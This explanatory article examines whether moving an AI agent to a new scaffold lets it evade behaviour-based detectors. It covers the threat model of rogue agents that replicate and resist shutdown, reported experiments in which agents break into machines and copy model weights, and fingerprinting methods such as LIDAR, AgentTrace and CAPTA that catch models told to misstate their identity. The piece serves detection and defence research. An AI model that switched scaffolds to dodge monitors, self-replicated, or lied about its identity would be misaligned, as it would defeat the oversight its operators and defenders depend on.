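# How changing an AI agent's scaffold affects its capability and its detectability

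## Models, scaffolds and what a detector can observe

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or clicking through a website, and reading the results. It works inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and control loop. The same model can behave differently in a different scaffold, so someone might be able to move a model to a new scaffold to evade a detector that learned to recognise it by its behaviour in the old one.

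The question matters when a person is misusing an agent, for example to break into computers, or when an AI system is running outside anyone's control. Neither is likely to identify the agent truthfully, so defenders may have to rely on behaviour-based detection, which means recognising an agent from its actions. Changing the scaffold takes ordinary programming and leaves the model's parameters as they were, whereas retraining a model to act differently takes data, skill and computing power.

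Engineers often say "harness" where others say "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, treats the two words as near-synonyms.

### The agent loop

Nearly all agents run on the same basic cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The scaffold first builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex this includes general instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request. The scaffold sends the context to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the context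 and sends everything back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one user request, and it ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

A model can act on a computer only through its scaffold. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress that the scaffold has to check a proposed action, run it and observe the result, and that it may reject or repair the action before running it. The model and the scaffold therefore jointly produce the trajectory, which is the ordered record of actions, tool results and messages in one run. Two trajectories may differ because the model chose differently or because the scaffold offered it different choices.

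### The parts of a scaffold

Guo and colleagues divide the scaffold into six parts and Barbaste and colleagues into seven, but the divisions overlap heavily. For detection, the parts that matter most are those that can change an agent's visible behavior.

Instructions are the most obvious part of a scaffold. Codex comes with separate instruction files for different models, and users can add their own. Tools determine which actions an agent can take and what each one looks like in a log. mini-swe-agent, a research scaffold from Princeton and Stanford, has a single tool, the bash command line, according to its project page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 43 tools in the version that Barbaste and colleagues examined.

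A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so its memory needs managing. mini-swe-agent keeps every message. Once a conversation passes a threshold length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. An agent that has lost detail in this way may reopen a file it has already read, and an observer could easily mistake that for a habit of the model.

Scaffolds also differ in how they detect stuck agents, what limits they set and how they end a run. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, checks for five patterns that suggest an agent is stuck, such as the same action repeatedly producing the same error. OpenCode, another open-source scaffold, gives an ordinary shell command two minutes by default, according to its *Tools* documentation, while mini-swe-agent caps the number of steps and the cost. In most scaffolds the model's final message ends the run, but Hermes, a scaffold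 from Nous Research, has a verification check that can keep the agent working. If an agent always checks its work before finishing, the cause may be code like this rather than the model.

A scaffold can change with the model. OpenCode gives supported GPT models a patch tool and gives other models separate tools for editing and writing files. Swapping the model in OpenCode may therefore change the tools too, and a detector that separates GPT from Claude there could be detecting the different tools. The "Bash Only" leaderboard of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, avoids this by running every model in mini-swe-agent with the same configuration.

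### One repair in two scaffolds

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used three coding tasks to tell models apart and ran each task in two versions. In one task, a code repository contains a faulty function called is_even, which should report whether a number is even. The agent has to run the test script, fix the function and confirm that the tests pass.

Suppose one model does this job first in mini-swe-agent, with only a command line, and then in OpenCode, with tools for searching and editing. Going by the documentation of the two scaffolds, the runs could look like this:

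| Stage | Command line only | Search and edit tools |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | bash command that starts the test script | shell tool, same script |
| Find the function | bash command that searches the files | grep tool, which returns paths, line numbers and previews |
| Read the code | bash command that prints the file | read tool, which returns numbered lines |
| Fix the bug | bash command that rewrites the faulty line | edit tool, with the old text and the new text |
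| Confirm the fix | bash command that starts the test script | shell tool, same script |

A log that keeps only tool names would show five identical entries for the run in mini-swe-agent and a mixture of four tools for the run in OpenCode. OpenCode's edit tool normally fails unless the old text matches exactly one place in the file, so a careless edit produces an error and probably a second attempt, whereas a careless bash command may change the wrong line without producing an error. mini-swe-agent also runs each command in a new shell, so changing folder in one command has no effect on the next, and the model has to keep giving the location.

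The order of work is the same in both runs: test, look, edit, test again. The runs may well also share the corrected line of code and some decisions that neither scaffold forces, such as whether to run the tests after the last edit. In one version of the task, Wang and colleagues made the first test run fail with a temporary error and recorded whether the agent retried immediately, looked into the cause or started changing code. Choices like these are good candidates for model behaviour that survives a change of scaffold, if any does.

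Wang and colleagues convert each scaffold's records into shared roles, such as inspecting something, modifying it, or running it with or without success. A bash command can do any of these things, so the conversion uses the command's arguments and result as well as the tool's name.

Both scaffolds in this example let the model choose the order of steps, but some scaffolds fix it in advance. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared recorded runs of Claude 3.5 in two scaffolds on 289 SWE-bench tasks. SWE-agent lets the model decide what to do next, while Agentless follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing a repair and checking it. In Agentless the model took 13 steps whether or not it solved the problem. In SWE-agent it took about 33 on average, ranging from 20 on tasks that both scaffolds solved to 37 on tasks that neither did. The pair of actions most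 typical of Agentless runs was one test followed by another, while for SWE-agent it was a test followed by an edit. The order of actions in an Agentless run would therefore give a detector a good deal of information about the scaffold and very little about Claude, although the content of the repair would still come from the model.

### Four questions for a detector

"Detection" can mean at least four things: determining whether a visitor is automated, which model an agent uses, which scaffold it uses, or whether it is doing harm. People tend to confuse these, and answering one well can leave the others unanswered.

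Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website that records its visitors in detail and sent it human users, three conventional web crawlers and six AI agents. Their classifier predicts whether a visit is automated and, if so, which agent made it. Three of the agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences between them must come mainly from their scaffolds. AutoGen sent inconsistent information about which browser it was using, and Browser Use sent combinations of request headers that break the rules real browsers follow. Clues like these identify the software that drives the browser. They would probably remain if Browser Use ran on a different model, and would presumably disappear if GPT-5.4-mini ran in a different scaffold.

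The other three agents came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each with its own model and scaffold. The classifier can identify these products, but the experiment can't show how much of the signal comes from the model rather than the scaffold.

Naming the model requires a different design. It usually starts with enrolment, the collection of labelled examples of known models to compare with later behaviour. A closed-set detector then picks the best match from its list, even when the true model is not on it. An open-set detector may also answer "none of these". *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of agents that operate web browsers, found that an open-set detector does not necessarily handle a model well just because the model is easy to pick out from a known list. For an unfamiliar agent, "none of these" is the useful answer, because the website's owner then knows to start collecting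 examples.

Identifying an agent's model and scaffold does not establish harm, because the same combination can repair a company's login page or attack it. Kang and colleagues' classifier would give the same label to an agent that reads a page with permission and to one that copies the page against the owner's wishes. Conversely, a security team can notice that someone is copying a customer database without knowing which model is responsible, or whether a model is involved at all. A change of scaffold might therefore defeat a detector that identifies models but do little against one that looks for stolen data, since the agent still has to move the data out of the company's systems.

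### Who can see what

Which of these questions a defender can answer depends a great deal on where the defender stands.

The company that serves the model has the fullest view of the exchange between model and scaffold. Bolin explains that Codex sends the instructions, the tool list and the conversation so far with every request. A provider that receives all this knows which model it is serving and hardly needs to infer the scaffold from its behavior, because the tool list may identify it. But the provider learns the results of actions only as the scaffold reports them, and it may not keep what it receives. OpenAI, for example, offers some customers the option of not having their data stored. Without stored data, it would be hard to piece together a pattern across many days.

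In the set-up of Wang and colleagues, the machine that runs the scaffold records messages, actions, tool results, file changes and the final answer, but not the model's parameters or how the remote service routes each request. A developer can therefore watch every step an agent takes and still not know whether the service has quietly substituted another model, which is the problem their method addresses. Their developer, however, owns the machine, keeps the scaffold fixed and chooses the tasks. When an intruder runs the agent, the intruder controls the machine, the scaffold and the tasks. A cloud company that rents out the machine ordinarily sees payment details, processor use and network traffic, and would need special access to read the scaffold's logs.

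Whoever carries the traffic, such as an internet provider or the operator of a company firewall, sees even less. Encryption hides the content but not the addresses, timing or volume. Part of the opening of each encrypted connection is also readable, including a list of the encryption methods that the connecting software supports. That list depends on the networking software, so it is more useful for identifying the scaffold than the model. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier system, AgentPrint, that identified agents from the timing and volume of encrypted traffic between user and agent.

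The operator of the target system sees whatever reaches it, which for a website means connection details, request headers, the timing of requests and, if the page carries a suitable script, mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing. Kang and colleagues recorded all of these without installing anything on the visitor's side. The agents from Anthropic and Google sent almost identical network traffic but could be told apart by their use of mouse and keyboard. In *Known By Their Actions*, timing was the strongest clue to the model under normal conditions. Its source is hard to identify, however, because a pause between two clicks can include the model's computing time, network delay and any waiting built into the scaffold.

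The target's operator does not see the agent's instructions, its tool list or anything it does elsewhere. The is_even repair has no outside target, since the work stays in a local folder.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, and scaffolds make it easy to switch to one. Users can point Codex at any server that supports the same interface, and mini-swe-agent works with practically any model because it does not need the model to support tool calls. An operator who runs the model privately sends no prompts to an outside company, so no company can read the tool list, notice a suspicious pattern or close the account. If the operator also owns the hardware, there is no cloud company to ask either. A detector can then observe only the network and the target, where there is the least evidence and where traces of the model are mixed with traces of the scaffold.

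Defenders can also download the same model and collect reference data for it in as many scaffolds as they like. But Wang and colleagues needed separate reference data for each of their three scaffolds, and defenders won't have any for a scaffold that an operator has just written.

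## The view that changing scaffolds is a cheap way to avoid recognition

If detectors depend on reference data, an operator who keeps changing scaffolds may be able to stay ahead of them. In its strongest form, the argument for this view has seven premises:

1. A scaffold consists of text and code, so an operator can change it without training the model again.
2. Many scaffolds are public and a new one can be short, so variants are easy to get.
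3. The same model behaves differently in different scaffolds.
4. Behaviour-based detectors learn from past behaviour, so they recognise unfamiliar agent configurations less reliably than familiar ones.
5. At least some unfamiliar configurations still do the operator's task well enough to be useful.
6. Agents that a detector misses run for longer and make more copies, and the copies keep the scaffold.
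7. Defenders need longer to learn a new scaffold than operators need to produce one.

If all seven hold, a population of agents spread over many scaffolds will include some that a given detector misses, and those agents will become a growing share of the population. Nobody has to plan this or retrain a model. A person who misuses an agent directly can avoid detection without any copying, by trying several scaffolds and keeping one that goes unnoticed.

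The argument combines ideas from separate sources, so it shouldn't count as any one author's position. The scenario of agents that spread and resist shutdown comes from METR, which tests what AI models can do. The account of selection comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and the best evidence on how much scaffolds vary comes from the source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues.

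### Agents that copy themselves

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Recognition matters a great deal in this scenario because defenders can't switch the agents off from a single place and have to find every copy.

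RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, tests the steps that such an agent would need: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights (its trained parameters), installing the model on other computers and keeping it running there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. But RepliBench scored the tasks separately, and a model that can do each step may still fail to do them all in a row.

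AISI reported in December 2025 that models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources.

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, then combined these steps. They told an agent to break into another machine and install a working copy there, including the weights, scaffold and prompt. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it copied Qwen's weights because it can't access its own. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%. In another demonstration,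 Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

These were easy targets. Each had one deliberate weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection, and the researchers gave the agent the target's address. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues themselves think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors.

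*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), the newest evaluation, describes experiments at Anthropic on much cheaper hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, went further, carrying out a simplified replication sequence across eight emulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

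However, GLM-5.2 installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself, and ran on a separate server throughout. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small self-copying models could follow soon afterwards. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that some outside experts called the warning "vendor exaggeration".

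A language model can copy itself from one poorly defended server to another when the servers have data-centre processors, but nobody has yet shown a small model completing the whole process on household devices. These devices are also slow. Fifteen Android TV boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day, and a long agent run can use more than that.

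An agent that could spread might not try to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 evaluation, found that models with identical replication success rates can differ widely in risk. According to Air and colleagues, it also found that over half of the tested models attempted replication under operational pressure, whereas AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts. An agent's inclinations matter less when a person has told it to spread, and every model that completed Palisade's task is available to the public.

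### How selection could act on scaffolds

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection can act on AI systems because it doesn't depend on biology. It requires the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks is mainly concerned that competition between companies and between countries will favour selfish agents. He writes about AI agents in general, but the conditions apply to scaffolds too.

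Variation is the easiest condition to meet. Two copies of one model can have different tools, instructions, memory or retry limits. One of Hendrycks's examples depends only on instructions. Most firms tell their agents not to break the law, while a less responsible firm tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. All of these firms could be using the same model.

Inheritance requires a new agent to keep something of the old agent's scaffold. In Palisade's chain of four machines, each copy received the same scaffold and prompt, so inheritance was close to perfect. A scaffold can also pass on what an agent has learned. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by their predecessors and that their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Such notes are part of an agent's memory, and therefore of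 its scaffold, and can be passed on without retraining. This result concerns task success, and another experiment would be needed to find out whether notes can preserve behaviour that a detector misses.

Hendrycks points out that imitation is enough to pass something on, as long as each generation resembles the last. A person who reads about a successful scaffold and writes a similar one has also passed it on, even without copying it exactly.

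Differences in survival are where detection comes in, and simple arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at copying succeeds, and *n* the number of attempts an agent makes before someone shuts it down. The average number of working copies per agent is then

*R* = *p* × *n*

and the population grows only if *R* is above 1. At the third machine in a separate series of Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. At that rate an agent needs about 17 attempts to produce one copy, or about 70 if refusals count as failures. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might take between 8 and 17 hours, provided that the agent can find 17 suitable targets.

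A scaffold can change both *p* and *n*. When Palisade's agents got in but didn't finish the copy, the usual causes were an overfull context or a transfer that timed out. A different scaffold might handle both better, which would change *p*. The scaffold also affects *n* if the detector recognises agents in one scaffold sooner than agents in another.

In a made-up case, agents in a familiar scaffold succeed in 20% of attempts but are detected and shut down after four attempts, so *R* is 0.8 and their number slowly falls. Agents in a new scaffold succeed in only 10% of attempts but last for 20, so *R* is 2. If there are 99 familiar agents and one new one at the start, and each generation replaces the last, there are about 32 of each after five generations. The new scaffold has spread even though it halved the success rate. If it had cut the success rate to 4%, *R* would have been 0.8 for both,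 and avoiding the detector for longer would have given the new agents no advantage.

The same case shows that inheritance and variation conflict. An agent that rewrote its scaffold for every copy would produce plenty of variety but lose whatever had worked. If half the copies made by agents in the new scaffold went back to the familiar one, each of those agents would leave only one successor in the new scaffold, and their number would stop growing.

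There are other reasons to expect selection to be weaker in practice than in this example. Different organisations use different detectors, and one may easily detect a scaffold that another misses. Selection might also favour agents that copy faster or choose easier targets, regardless of their scaffolds. It also needs many copies over many generations, whereas Palisade's longest chain had three steps. A person who deliberately compares scaffolds could get the same effect much sooner, so the argument is more immediately relevant to misuse than to a rogue AI lineage (a line of uncontrolled copies that inherit their configuration).

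### Existing scaffolds and newly written ones

An operator can vary the scaffold by choosing among existing ones or creating new ones on demand. Defenders can collect reference data in advance only for the existing ones.

Existing scaffolds vary widely. The eleven that Barbaste and colleagues examined total roughly four million lines of code, while the smallest, mini-swe-agent, has about 100. Some differences would probably show in a trajectory. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, has thirteen formats for editing files, and Codex can have the model write code that calls several tools, while most scaffolds have it call each tool separately. Aider is designed to use a single agent, whereas an agent in Claude Code can start other agents and give them parts of the job.

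But the scaffolds are also becoming more alike. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight of them a few months apart and found that developers had begun to copy one another closely. Codex's developers copied, word for word, Claude Code's names for hooks, which are points where users can insert their own code. Nine of the eleven scaffolds now support the same format for "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular jobs, and eight support MCP, a common standard for connecting tools. There is therefore less variety than the number of scaffolds suggests, and a detector trained on one scaffold may work better on those that imitate it.

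The same convergence makes it easier to switch scaffolds. Codex can import a user's sessions and settings from Claude Code, and OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI interchangeably. Omnigent, a system from Databricks, controls eleven scaffolds through one interface. For users of such software, moving a model to another scaffold may take little more than changing a setting.

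Writing a new scaffold is not much harder. Barbaste and colleagues include a working example of 90 lines. They also note that mini-swe-agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The developers reported these scores themselves, using different models at different times, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a scaffold doesn't have to be large to be useful. The larger systems mostly add safety controls, error recovery, cost management and room for extensions, and an intruder may not care about all of these.

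An agent could also rewrite its own scaffold. Hendrycks expected in 2023 that AI systems would be able to copy their own code and edit any part of it as easily as any other program. Barbaste and colleagues cite a system that already improves scaffolds automatically.

Some variety appears without anyone designing it. Air and colleagues list differences between copies among the obstacles to detection. The copies had different folder locations, start-up scripts and configuration formats, although the researchers had varied some of these themselves. Such differences could defeat a detector that looks for a particular file, but we can learn little from them about behaviour-based detection, because the agents' tools and control loop stayed the same.

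A population of agents could vary in more than its scaffolds. The Anthropic researchers quoted in The Indian Express suggest that a realistic worst case would be a "swarm of different models" on different hardware, using several ways of replicating. A defender would then have to recognise many combinations of model and scaffold, and enrolling one model in every known scaffold would cover only part of the swarm.

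### The Pyramid of Pain

The argument challenges reasoning that is widely used in computer security. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco drew the "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks the clues defenders use by how hard they are for an intruder to change. File hashes are at the bottom. They are short codes computed from a file's contents, so they change whenever the file does. Network addresses and domain names come next, then the traces left by the intruder's software, then the software itself. Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the intruder's habits, are at the top.

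Bianco's reasoning is about human intruders. A team can get a new network address in minutes, but it has to learn and practise a new way of breaking in and moving through networks. Defenders who can recognise the team's habits are therefore much harder to evade than defenders who block its addresses.

Some of an AI agent's habits, such as always checking its work before finishing, come from its scaffold. An operator can change these habits by editing the scaffold, and the agent needs no practice before it acts differently. The difficulty of changing them therefore drops from the top of the pyramid to somewhere near the bottom.

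Other habits come from the task, so a new scaffold doesn't remove them. For example, an agent that copies its own model has to move or download the weights whatever scaffold it uses, and the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B come to about 119 gigabytes. According to Futurism, O'Reilly told *The Guardian* that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after every break-in would make a great deal of noise. The signal isn't conclusive, since companies that work with AI routinely move large models, and a smaller model would produce less traffic. An operator could also keep the model on one server and direct other machines from there, as in the Anthropic test with GLM-5.2, but shutting down that server would stop the whole operation.

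O'Reilly also points out that malware has been spreading copies of itself for decades, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Defenders can watch for network scanning and unexpected transfers without identifying the agent. The challenge to Bianco's reasoning is therefore most serious for detectors that try to identify a model from incidental choices, such as whether it reruns the tests after its last edit. A scaffold can override those choices without affecting the agent's task.

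### Which premises need testing

Some of the premises are already secure. Scaffolds do consist of text and code, and Barbaste and colleagues show that many are public and that a working one can be very short. Oderinwale's comparison of SWE-agent and Agentless leaves little doubt that one model can produce very different trajectories in two scaffolds. The remaining premises make empirical claims that could turn out to be false:

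| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Detectors fail on unfamiliar scaffolds | A detector trained on some scaffolds recognises the same model in one that it has never seen |
| Agents in unfamiliar scaffolds stay useful | The same model does much worse on the same tasks after the change |
| Operators change faster than defenders | Defenders can update a detector in less time than an operator needs to build and test a working scaffold |
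| Missed agents leave more copies | Agents in the scaffolds that detectors miss copy themselves too rarely to spread |

A new scaffold does not necessarily defeat a detector trained on past behaviour, because the detector may have learned something that every scaffold leaves unchanged, such as how a model words its messages or reacts to an unexpected error. Wang and colleagues needed separate reference data for each scaffold, which suggests that scaffolds affect detection, but not that a new one would prevent it.

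The claim about copying is the hardest to test. Researchers can use a sealed network to measure how often agents in different scaffolds copy themselves, but how long an agent survives outside that network depends on real defenders, and nobody can responsibly release self-copying agents to find out.

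## The view that the model remains recognisable

If a model keeps its habits across scaffolds, defenders may not need reference data for every scaffold. On this view, the scaffold determines which actions are available, but the model's weights determine what the agent inspects, whether it checks its work, how it recovers from errors and how it words its messages. Changing the scaffold doesn't change the weights, so an operator who wanted to remove these habits would have to retrain the model or use a different one.

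Wang and colleagues give an example in which three models used OpenCode to fix the same small function. DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file before finishing. MiniMax M3 explained its steps as it went, looked at related code and ran the unit tests. The scaffold was the same in all three runs, so it can't explain the differences. Oderinwale found such differences on a larger scale and could identify the coding agent from recorded runs alone nearly 90% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

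These results show that models differ from one another within a scaffold, but not that each model behaves the same way across scaffolds. For example, Kimi might reread files in OpenCode but not in OpenHands, while MiniMax does the reverse. A detector with references for both scaffolds could then tell the two models apart in either one, but a detector that used its OpenCode references in OpenHands would confuse them. An operator who changes scaffolds to avoid detection is hoping that the detector only has references for the old one.

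### Setting the task or only watching

An observer can try to identify the model behind an agent through active fingerprinting, which involves giving the agent something to respond to, or passive fingerprinting, which involves only recording what the agent does for somebody else. Active tests make differences between models easier to see because they put every model in the same situation. But a company under attack usually can't get an intruder's agent to take a test, such as a coding task.

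LIDAR, the method of Wang and colleagues, is active, meaning that the observer runs the agent and sets it six coding jobs. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) goes further and dictates individual tool calls. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) requires much less control, because it lets the agent's user set the task and has a website interrupt the agent with multiple-choice questions.

*Known By Their Actions* uses a passive method that relies on a tracker running inside web pages. Trace, a method for recognising agents that attack computers, is also passive. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of such agents, Trace works from the commands an agent types on a honeypot, a decoy system built to attract intruders and record what they do.

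| Method | Who decides what the agent does | Evidence | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDAR | The observer | Actions, messages, test results, file changes | 24 models |
| AgentTrace | The observer | Errors and repairs in tool calls | 6 models |
| CAPTA | The user, with questions from the observer | Answers to the questions | 25 models |
| Web-page tracker | The user | Clicks, scrolling, typing, timing | 14 models |
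| Trace | The agent's operator | Shell commands | Model families |

### Six small coding jobs

LIDAR's six jobs form three pairs, and the two versions in each pair differ in one condition.

In the pair on checking, the agent has to fix a function that mishandles blank strings, and only one version tells it to run the tests before finishing. The pair on recovery uses the is_even repair, with and without a temporary error in the first test run. In the remaining pair, the agent has to make a function convert user names to lower case, but in one version an existing test wrongly requires the function to keep capitals. The instructions say to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so the observer can see whether the agent obeys or tries to satisfy the faulty test.

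The agent does each job in a fresh session, and the six trajectories together form one sample. LIDAR converts the sample into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe behaviour in a particular job, such as whether the agent ran a check after its last edit, or reported a successful test without having run one. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations across the six jobs of measures such as the choice of commands and how often the agent repeats a step. LIDAR keeps the results for both versions of a job as well as the difference between them, because the difference would be zero both for an agent that always tests and for one that never does. It ignores model names, file paths and response times.

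For enrolment, the researchers collected 15 samples of each model in each scaffold. LIDAR measures how far a new sample lies from a model's reference points with this formula:

*d*² = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)

Here *x* is the list of 272 numbers for the new sample and *m* is a reference point. *C* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies between repeated runs of the same model and which features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to differences in features that normally stay steady. Suppose repeated runs typically vary by 1 in the number of tests and by 4 in the number of files read, and the two are unrelated. If a new sample differs from the reference by 2 on both, the tests add 2²/1² = 4 to the squared distance and the files add only 2²/4² = 0.25. The formula also prevents ten overlapping measurements of one habit from counting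 as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Each enrolled sample supplies one reference point, which LIDAR first moves three quarters of the way towards the model's average, so that an unusual run has less influence. The model's score is then

*s* = log [average of exp(−*d*² / 2*t*)]

where the average covers all the model's reference points and *t*, which the researchers set to 4, controls how quickly a point loses influence with distance. LIDAR picks the model with the highest score. For open-set use, a separate detector looks at the scores and distances and decides whether to accept that choice.

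The results for the three scaffolds were:

| | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right model ranked first out of 24 | 91.39% | 98.89% | 96.30% |
| Same measure, best rival method | 77.08% | 81.25% | 66.67% |
| Enrolled models accepted and named correctly | 75.83% | 70.83% | 72.96% |
| Unknown models wrongly accepted | 15.00% | 11.67% | 12.33% |
| Balanced open-set accuracy | 80.42% | 79.58% | 80.32% |

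The best rival, Model Equality Testing, compares the text models produce, so its lower scores suggest that actions carry information that text alone doesn't. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the detector correctly names an enrolled model and how often it rejects an unknown one. Wang and colleagues enrolled 16 models, used four others to develop the detector and kept the last four for the final trial. Those last four all had close relatives among the enrolled models, which makes the trial fairly demanding. A stricter version of the detector wrongly accepted only 2.5% of unknown samples, but named only 58.8% of the enrolled ones.

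The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The full version averaged 95.14% accuracy on OpenCode and OpenHands. Accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points without the conflict between test and specification, 3.5 without the recovery jobs and 2.8 without the checking jobs. The evidence came from many habits. The strongest group of related features typically supplied about a tenth of it, and it took 25 groups in OpenCode, or 31 in OpenHands, to account for 80%. A single instruction such as "always run the tests" would therefore be unlikely to hide a model from LIDAR, although a new scaffold can change many habits at once.

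The main limitation is that the method needs separate references for each scaffold. Wang and colleagues chose the features and settings using OpenCode and OpenHands and applied them unchanged to mini-swe-agent, but collected new references there. The 96.30% result shows that the same procedure works in another scaffold, not that references from OpenCode would work in it. Ten groups of features, including the choice of commands and the step from editing to testing, were weighted heavily in both OpenCode and OpenHands. Models therefore differ in similar respects in the two scaffolds, but any one model may still act differently in each. The researchers acknowledge that identification through unknown scaffolds "remains untested".

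LIDAR was tested against two kinds of manipulation on a panel of six models. When the provider added instructions telling the model to hide or misstate its identity, LIDAR's accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.22% to 91.67% in mini-swe-agent. Rewording the final answer didn't change accuracy in either scaffold. Both manipulations were much milder than a change of scaffold, because the tools and control loop stayed the same and the instructions didn't ask the model to work differently.

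### Errors and repairs

AgentTrace focuses on one of these habits, recovery from errors. The observer tells the agent to call a tool with an awkward string of characters, copied exactly. Models split text into tokens differently, so one model may copy the string correctly while another adds a stray space, which makes the tool reject the call. The scaffold returns the error to the model, which tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

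The method records the first result, *E*, and then the repairs in order, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. It treats them as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each repair depends on the one before it. For a given model, the probability of the whole record is

*P*(*E*) × *P*(*r*₁ | *E*) × *P*(*r*₂ | *r*₁, *E*) × …

AgentTrace estimates these probabilities from earlier runs of each model. It then picks the model under which the observed records are most likely, with an adjustment so that long series of retries don't dominate.

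Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and five open-weight models instructed to claim to be GPT-4o. AgentTrace identified the right model 96.0% of the time with 50 strings per trial and 92.8% of the time with ten. Ignoring the order of the repairs reduced accuracy to 77.0%, and a classifier based on writing style reached 29.6%.

The order was most useful for separating closely related models. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B tokenise text the same way and tend to make the same first mistake, so that mistake alone separates them no better than chance. Adding the repairs raised accuracy on the pair to 93%. The larger model often made a structured correction that worked, whereas the smaller one tended to make small local changes and get stuck in a loop.

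Recovery habits evidently differ between models, even when the models are told to lie about their identity. However, all six models ran in the same scaffold, built with the LangChain library, with the same tools, error checks and retry rules. Zhao and colleagues kept these fixed because they were interested in a provider that swaps only the model. Error checks and retry rules determine what counts as a mistake and what feedback the model receives, so another scaffold could lead the same model to make a different series of repairs.

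### Questions with no right answer

Yan and colleagues tested the simpler method of asking a model what it is. They asked 25 models ten times each, and only 8% of the answers were correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini every time.

CAPTA uses questions about preferences instead. Asked for a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20 trials, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red in all 20. The wording has to be neutral to separate the models. Four models all picked the lion as the most iconic symbol of Africa, but when they were asked simply to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe, Kimi-K2.6 always the lion, Claude Sonnet 5 usually the elephant and Gemini-3.7-Flash usually the zebra.

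A website can present such questions in place of a CAPTCHA. Yan and colleagues generated 275 candidate questions and kept the 30 for which models suggested the most varied answers. They then had a language model remove options from each question's list, keeping the changes that made the models easier to tell apart. Each of the 25 models answered every question about 50 times to provide a reference.

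For each answer an agent gives, CAPTA looks up how often each known model gave the same answer, then adds up the logarithms of those frequencies for each model. If one model gives an answer 80% of the time and another gives it 10% of the time, that answer favours the first model by 8 to 1. Three independent answers of this kind favour it by 512 to 1, so a few questions can give strong evidence of which model the agent is using.

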